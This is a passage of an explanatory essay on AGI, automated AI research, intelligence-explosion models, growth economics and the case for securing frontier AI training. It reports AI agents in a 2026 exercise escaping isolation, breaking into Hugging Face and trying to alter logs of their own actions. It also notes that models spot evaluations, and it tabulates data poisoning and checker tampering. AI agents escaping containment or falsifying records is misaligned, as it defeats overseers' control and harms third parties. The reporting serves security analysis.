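# The stakes of superintelligence and the case for securing frontier AI training

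## AGI, superintelligence and what a training run produces

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled humans do. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. Both were speculative for decades. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI within the next ten years, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which was written at one of them, Google DeepMind. People disagree about how much such systems would change and whether the companies that train them protect their work well enough.

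### Matching whom, and at what

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in whom the machine has to match. Genewein and colleagues require it to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to test for them with the cognitive test batteries psychologists use on people, scored from 0 to 100 per cent. OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026).

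These bars are far apart. The median adult cannot draft a merger contract or read a mammogram, so a system at the median would meet the first bar and still leave much professional work to people. Morris and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a scale, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system above everyone. Another measure is whether an AI system can run a whole research project, regardless of its general ability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to research on AI itself, and mentions tentative extrapolations that AI systems would complete projects of several months by mid-2028.

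Because AGI and superintelligence have so many definitions, announcements that either has been reached carry little information. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was there, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. In November, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars able to drive themselves in all conditions (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026).

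Some researchers would drop the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is a poor standard for generality because it is not general in any meaningful sense, and that how quickly a system adapts to new tasks would be easier to measure. The objection has force, but it weakens arguments about security less than one might expect. Chan and colleagues note that systems could become superhuman in a few fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before they are superhuman in general. Such a system might be well worth stealing even if it met no definition of AGI.

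Genewein and colleagues set an unusually concrete bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that shaped much of the later debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A researcher who thought a thousand times faster than normal would get through ten years of thinking in under four days. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide the work, such as a million copies of one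 capable model that each examine a different drug candidate. A quality superintelligence solves problems that humans in practice cannot solve at all. The guide compares this with the difference between humans and other animals; a larger group of chimpanzees presumably still could not work out algebra.

Each form suits different tasks. Ten people searching the internet for one fact find it only a little sooner than one person would, but one person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. Bostrom thought any of the forms could eventually produce the others. A developer that owns a human-level model can, to a large extent, buy speed and numbers with more chips, but improving quality takes research.

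Chan and colleagues report that, at the end of 2026, the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR on 20 November, found that progress is also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle in everyday research are much shorter than benchmark trends imply.

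### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. In November 2026, frontier models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists all three as closed, meaning that customers send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the model itself stays on the company's or its partners' computers.

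The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected computing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment guided by experts from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers arrive at them.

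Teams first collect text, images and other material from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form the network can learn from. In the next stage, pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment. A program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little skill at following instructions.

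Reinforcement learning builds on the base model. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Sometimes people rate the answers, but in mathematics and programming an automatic checker can do so by verifying a proof or running a program's tests. Developers therefore build training environments, which combine a collection of tasks, a simulated workplace where the model attempts them, and a checker that scores the results. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer.

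Before release, the company tests the model, including for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. While testing continues, the company's own staff already work with the model. Chan and colleagues stress that companies first use the systems most relevant to AI research internally, so AI could take over much of that research without anyone outside noticing. The most capable model in existence at any given moment may therefore be one that no customer has seen.

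Frontier training is this whole process, and every stage leaves something that an intruder could take or alter.

| Stage | What it leaves behind | What a thief would get | What a saboteur could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Filtered training data | The labour of gathering and cleaning it | The examples, so as to teach a hidden behaviour |
| Pretraining | Weights of the base model, training code, records of experiments | A model ready for further training | Code or weights, with effects on later versions |
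| Reinforcement learning | Weights of the finished model, training environments | The finished abilities, and the means to train them into other models | The checker, so that it rewards the wrong conduct |
| Testing and internal use | Test results, versions with fewer safeguards | An unreleased model and a list of its weaknesses | The results, so that a faulty model passes |

Commercial AI products rely partly on separate software around the model, such as filters that block certain requests, to prevent harmful answers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those filters. Companies also deliberately keep versions with looser restrictions. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic sells only to customers it has verified, as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology.

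Algorithmic insights do not fit neatly into any row. They are the techniques and design know-how that make training or running models better or cheaper, and a company holds them in its code, experiment records, internal documents and what its staff know. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which better algorithms cut the compute (computing power) needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, and perhaps six for modern models. At the lower rate, a developer whose techniques are a year ahead needs a third of the compute to reach the same performance. A thief would not always gain that much. Chan and colleagues point out that some improvements help mainly at large scale; the transformer, the network design behind most current models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

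### Cheap to copy, expensive to run

Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimate that the data, staff and computing power needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The newest models have probably cost more, since Genewein and colleagues report that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Development is expensive because finding good weights takes months of computation on a vast number of chips, and developers must also pay for failed experiments and for staff who know which experiments to try.

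All of that spending produces a file containing the model's weights. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights of one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Someone who doesn't understand how the model was made can still copy it exactly. Genewein and colleagues count this lossless replication among the basic advantages of digital over biological intelligence, since a company has to find or train a second expert employee but needs only storage for a second copy of a model.

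To do any work, however, a stored copy must be loaded into the memory of running chips. The invented model above would fill thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running many copies in parallel would take many such groups of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI workers a large developer could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one benchmark of AI research, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be off by a factof of ten either way. They also assume that a system with the abilities of a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than present systems, which nobody can yet check.

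On the same assumptions, a thief with a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of twenty thousand researchers. Chips therefore limit what stolen weights are worth, but even this thief would have more research labor than a frontier company, which employs only thousands of researchers. The limit also weakens over time. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years, though the frontier would also have advanced by then.

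A developer can copy part of a model's ability without its weights by training a weaker model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to refine another of its models for about $10,000, excluding the cost of pretraining. Distillation needs an existing stronger model, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities even from models whose weights remain secret.

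### Security and safety

Information security specialists divide their work into three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. An intruder who copies a model's weights to a server abroad breaches it. Integrity means that nobody can change something without permission. A contractor breaches it by secretly adding examples to the training data that make the finished model write flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears. Availability means that the owner can use a system when needed. An attacker breaches it by cutting the power to a data centre and wiping the saved progress of a three-month training run.

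Security here means protection against adversaries, who range from amateurs to the intelligence services of the most capable states. The research institute RAND covers this range with five security levels. Safety means preventing harm by the system itself. A laboratory can have one without the other. Even perfect security would not correct a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a harmless model may be stored on a server that anyone can break into.

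Containment, which means keeping a model's actions inside the computing environment assigned to it, overlaps with security against intruders once the model can act as the intruder. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) to work on hacking exercises, supposedly in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. OpenAI had failed to contain its agents, and Hugging Face had suffered an ordinary breach of confidentiality. Some defences therefore help with both problems. For example, a training network with no outside connection makes it harder for a spy to steal the weights or for a model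 to escape.

The argument for securing frontier AI training is that AGI and superintelligence could change economies, the balance of power and human control over the future so deeply that the laboratories training them need the protection states give their most important secrets.

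## Can AI research done by AI speed itself up?

The argument for very large consequences begins with AI research. If AI systems can do the work of the people who build them, the next systems may arrive sooner, and those may in turn speed up the development of later ones. The mathematician I. J. Good published this idea in 1965, and the philosopher Ord (2026) quotes the central passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design machines better than itself, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

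### From better machines to an explosion

Good's conclusion needs a further assumption, since each machine might improve on the last by less and less. David Chalmers, another philosopher, spelled it out in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as humans, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

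1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. For Chalmers, "before long" could mean centuries and "soon after" decades. All three premises assume that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision not to build the systems.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence, or in some particular kind of it, always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers. If the thesis holds, it can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and after 25 steps intelligence has grown more than tenfold. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence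 never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Good's premise that each machine can design a better one is true in both cases.

David Thorstad disputes this growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that much of the evidence is against it. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Chipmakers kept doubling chip density for decades, but the last doublings took about eighteen times as many researchers as those of the early 1970s. A process also can't go faster than its slowest essential part, and physics limits how small circuits can get. Finally, Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in areas such as chess ratings and weather forecasts.

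Some of these objections are weaker than others. Physical limits mean that an explosion must end, but not necessarily soon. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to reach infinity, and notes that growth could be explosive over a very large range before it levels off. The chess ratings matter less than they seem to, because the loop doesn't require each machine to be much cleverer than the last. If a better algorithm halves the computing power that an automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Ord calls this a labour explosion.

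The point that ideas get harder to find is more difficult to answer, because it applies to every kind of improvement. But the chip industry kept doubling transistor density because its workforce grew fast enough to compensate. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on whether a workforce of AI systems would also grow fast enough.

### A research workforce made of software

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, centre their argument on the research workforce. As AI systems take over research tasks, they enlarge the effective workforce. That workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. This loop is also called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

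Chan and colleagues focus on software, by which they mean algorithms, data, code and training methods. A company can use a software improvement in its own research almost at once, while a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction to put to use. Earlier technologies also had feedback loops. Engineers, for example, have long designed chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips. AI research may be different because AI systems could take over nearly all the steps, so that each improvement speeds up nearly all of the work.

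Full automation would start with a large jump in the research workforce. Even the low end of the estimate for OpenAI's chips, 2 million researcher-equivalents, is hundreds of times the research staff of any frontier company. That workforce would then grow as models became cheaper to run. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of cheaper hardware but with much of the fall due to software. At such rates, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

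However, more AI researchers would not necessarily make more discoveries. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. But if running costs stay as low as the estimate assumes, the number of AI researchers is unlikely to be the constraint once they can do the work.

### When the loop accelerates

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on two quantities, which economists of innovation have long used. Let S be the level of software, for instance the amount of research a given set of chips can do, and let L be the amount of research labour. Up to a constant, the growth rate of S is

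(1/S) · dS/dt = S^(−β) · L^λ.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as S rises, which slows the growth of S for a given amount of labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as much because some of them duplicate each other's work.

As long as humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, L is proportional to S if the number of chips is fixed, because doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Substituting S for L makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if the ratio r = λ/β is above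 1.

The returns to research effort, r, are roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In principle, one can calculate r from historical data. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every 18 months and software efficiency doubles every 12, both at steady rates, r is 18/12, or 1.5.

If r = 1.5 and λ = 1, then β is two thirds, and each doubling takes 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling after full automation takes four months, the second takes a little over three. The first ten doublings take about 17 months in total, after which the pace is ten times what it was at the start. The table shows how sensitive this is to r, with λ and the length of the first doubling unchanged.

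| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Doublings until the pace is tenfold | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | Never | – |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 20 | 33 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 10 | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 7 | 13 months |

Chan and colleagues also arrive at about 17 months, with slightly different numbers. They take their exponents from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), which estimated r from historical data in three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The average exponents are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

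There is reason to doubt these exponents. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Ord explains that in the growth theory behind the equation, λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. The figure is plausibly high because computing power grew alongside the workforce, and the estimate attributes the effects of both to the researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias r upwards. With their ratio of about 1.39 but a λ of 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast. If r is also too high, there may be no acceleration at all.

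The 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure labour by counting published authors, which can miss people in neighbouring fields who contributed. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after pretraining, the source of much recent progress, and this omission may bias them downwards.

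After ten doublings, when the pace has risen tenfold, software would also be about a thousand times as efficient as it was at the start. Economists have tested their equation on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds for growth anywhere near this fast.

### What could slow the loop down

The equation already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. It leaves out data, chips for experiments, training time, and tasks that AI cannot do.

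AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. If twenty million of them replaced two thousand humans and the company set aside as many chips for experiments as before, each would have a ten-thousandth of what a human researcher had. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown for the point that progress would probably be slower than it is today if all the most brilliant people in the world worked at one frontier company with a hundredth of its current computing power.

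The outcome depends on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But experiments may not have to grow that way. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. However, some techniques show their full value only at large scale. This friction seems the most able to stop an explosion outright, and the companies hold most of the data that would settle the matter.

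A shortage of training data would limit progress more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. Automatic checkers reduce the need for both kinds of data in mathematics and programming. AI research shares some of this advantage because an agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the model improves. Biology has no such quick check because cell cultures grow no faster than before. An intelligence explosion might therefore advance AI's abilities in AI research and programming far beyond its abilities in other fields.

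The tasks AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI systems did 90 per cent of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take a tenth of the time. To cut that to a hundredth, AI would also have to do nine tenths of the remaining work. Pistillo and colleagues quote a finding by Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a human. Part of that wait will disappear once companies let the model do more without human approval. Another part reflects a lack of ability. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

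A theoretical result by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) weakens this objection. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, explosive growth remains possible despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. No one has good data on which tasks will be automated last. The derivation above assumes that every important task has already been automated, so its 17 months start only then.

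Finally, training runs take three months or more. In the worked example, the seventh doubling takes one month and the tenth takes two weeks, so the model would have to improve several times within a single run of today's length well before progress is ten times as fast. Developers can partly get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining, or by finding methods that reach a given ability with less training. How much these workarounds can help is unknown.

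Ord's analysis centres on this delay. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Many published models produce such a date, but Ord attributes this partly to the form of the equation. If growth follows S · log S instead of a power of S, progress still outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite. A minimum generation time may not be very reassuring in practice, because if every three-month generation made software four times as efficient, it would be 256 times as efficient after a year.

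### What companies and outside evaluators have measured

In 2026, companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do, and Pistillo and colleagues collect several of them. By November, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

Anthropic's automation index is more informative, because it grades research by who directs it. At the level called "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task while people direct them closely and make the decisions. More than 90 per cent of the company's AI research was at or above that level in August 2026. The share at the next level, where Claude leads the work and people supervise from a distance, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude did not work with full autonomy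 in any category that Anthropic measured. People still choose the directions of research, although in one recent project that was their only meaningful contribution.

Figures like these show who does the work but are weak evidence of how fast it goes. An assistant that writes 90 per cent of the code might speed up research very little if coding was not the bottleneck. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a marked speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed more uncertainty. It gave a central estimate just below two and described that figure as more likely too high than too low, but still called a true value above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

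Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

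The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on this index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including unreleased models raised the figure from Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can mark, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

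Anthropic's own staff gave a far higher estimate in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research in which people found it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Even an accurate estimate would not show that research had sped up as much, since a programmer who works twelve times as fast may spend longer waiting for experiments to finish.

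Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, knowing how to organise automated research is now among a laboratory's most valuable algorithmic insights.

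METR thought that Anthropic's public account in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has since announced that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR believes Anthropic already meets it.

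### From a doubled pace to a loop that sustains itself

An intelligence explosion requires faster research to produce AI systems that raise the pace further, and to keep doing so without outside help. A doubling of pace does not by itself show that this has begun. If AI assistants doubled a company's speed and then stopped getting better at research, the company would make two years of progress every year from then on, but its pace would never rise again.

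In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call this condition self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems alone are enough to keep AI progress accelerating, even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Drawing on this work, Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains so far have not reached the threshold, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. To say more, researchers would need data that companies don't publish on how they divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers.

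METR's results are consistent with a strengthening feedback loop. AI's contribution to the acceleration has grown over the past year, and METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next twelve months. However, it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this automation would accelerate AI's capabilities. That seems right, since there are now many measurements of automation but few direct measurements of r.

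### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself during 2027. For most of 2026, its members expected this to happen later. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were only slightly earlier.

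In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's assessment that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Taking 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.) This is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before the update, even the group's most aggressive model had given a probability under 4 per cent to such a speed-up by November.

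All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that an AI system will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

Several simple extrapolations support them. If the models' judgement about which research to pursue keeps improving at the recent rate, a superhuman researcher would arrive in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and using the staff's own reports of productivity gives mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. The median moved later when the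 group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks. Nearly all of them draw on data from one company, and one uses staff surveys of a kind METR considers very weak evidence. The February date comes from a model that had just failed badly, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why. Small changes in an exponential trend can also move the date by years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter of Lifland and colleagues' earlier model, which controls whether the growth of task length itself speeds up, could shift the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative, which has 8 parameters instead of 33, put nearly full automation around 2032, but it dates from February and so does not account for the acceleration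 at Anthropic.

Others who take the new evidence seriously have changed their forecasts less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them within a few years rather than months. It also quotes a sceptic who found that METR's published report "is missing too much". Cotra, who defends the short forecasts, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

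## What superintelligence could do to growth, science and technology

AI research that speeds itself up would change the economy only if AI could also do the other work that produces goods and discoveries, from designing drugs to laying cables. World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, doubling roughly every 23 years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked whether AI could raise the rate above 30 per cent, which he calls explosive growth. At 30 per cent, output doubles in under three years and is nearly fourteen times as large after ten.

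### When output buys workers

Growth theory explains output by labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and technology, meaning ideas about how to use the other two. Ideas differ from labour and capital because any number of people can use the same one at once. A second solar-panel factory needs its own workers and machines, but it can use the same panel design as the first. Doubling the workers and machines therefore doubles output even without new ideas, and more than doubles it if research has also improved the design.

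For most of history, this made growth speed up. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson cites estimates that world growth first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The loop ended around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Higher output still paid for more machines and better schooling, but it no longer led to more people. Income per head in the leading economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2 per cent a year.

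AI could close the loop again. If a company can buy an AI worker the way it buys a machine, more output pays for more workers, who produce more output and more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the condition under which growth then accelerates. Write output as

Y = A · K^d,

where A is technology and K is everything the economy can build more of, now including AI workers. Each doubling of cumulative research doubles A r times, where r is the returns to research effort, this time for the whole economy instead of AI software. When both K and cumulative research double, output rises by a factor of 2^(d+r). If d + r is above 1, output more than doubles, so the economy can afford the next doubling of its inputs sooner.

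Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy, far below the estimates for AI software. As long as people do the work, K contains only machines and buildings, and d is about 0.3. r and d then add up to 0.62, so growth doesn't accelerate. If AI could do all the work, d might be close to 1, because a second copy of every factory and its AI staff would produce as much as the first. The sum would then be 1.32, and doubling the inputs would multiply output by two and a half. Growth would accelerate even if d were 0.7.

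The historical evidence for this mechanism is suggestive but thin. Davidson describes a study in which the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from one another. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, as the theory predicts. But Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, and all figures for ancient growth are rough. Most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution rather than a continuous acceleration, which gives less reason to expect growth to accelerate again.

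Growth could become explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and let the economy invest in AI workers and ordinary capital. In this model, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if the computing hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost no more than $150,000 · s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. Assuming the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, they estimate the cost at about $15,000 at 2023 prices. The economy would then have to invest a fifth of its output, which Western countries have done in the past. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. Falling hardware prices make the condition easier to meet over time. But the calculation leaves out robot bodies for physical work, and chip prices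 would rise if every company wanted AI workers at once.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 per cent. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then causes explosive growth. His estimate for AI's arrival dates from 2021 and now looks low, but the one-third estimate still shows how unsure he was about the economics even if the technology arrives. Most economists have been more sceptical. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that growth per head would average less than 5 per cent a year up to 2100, although the survey had not prompted them to consider advanced AI.

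### A century of science in ten years

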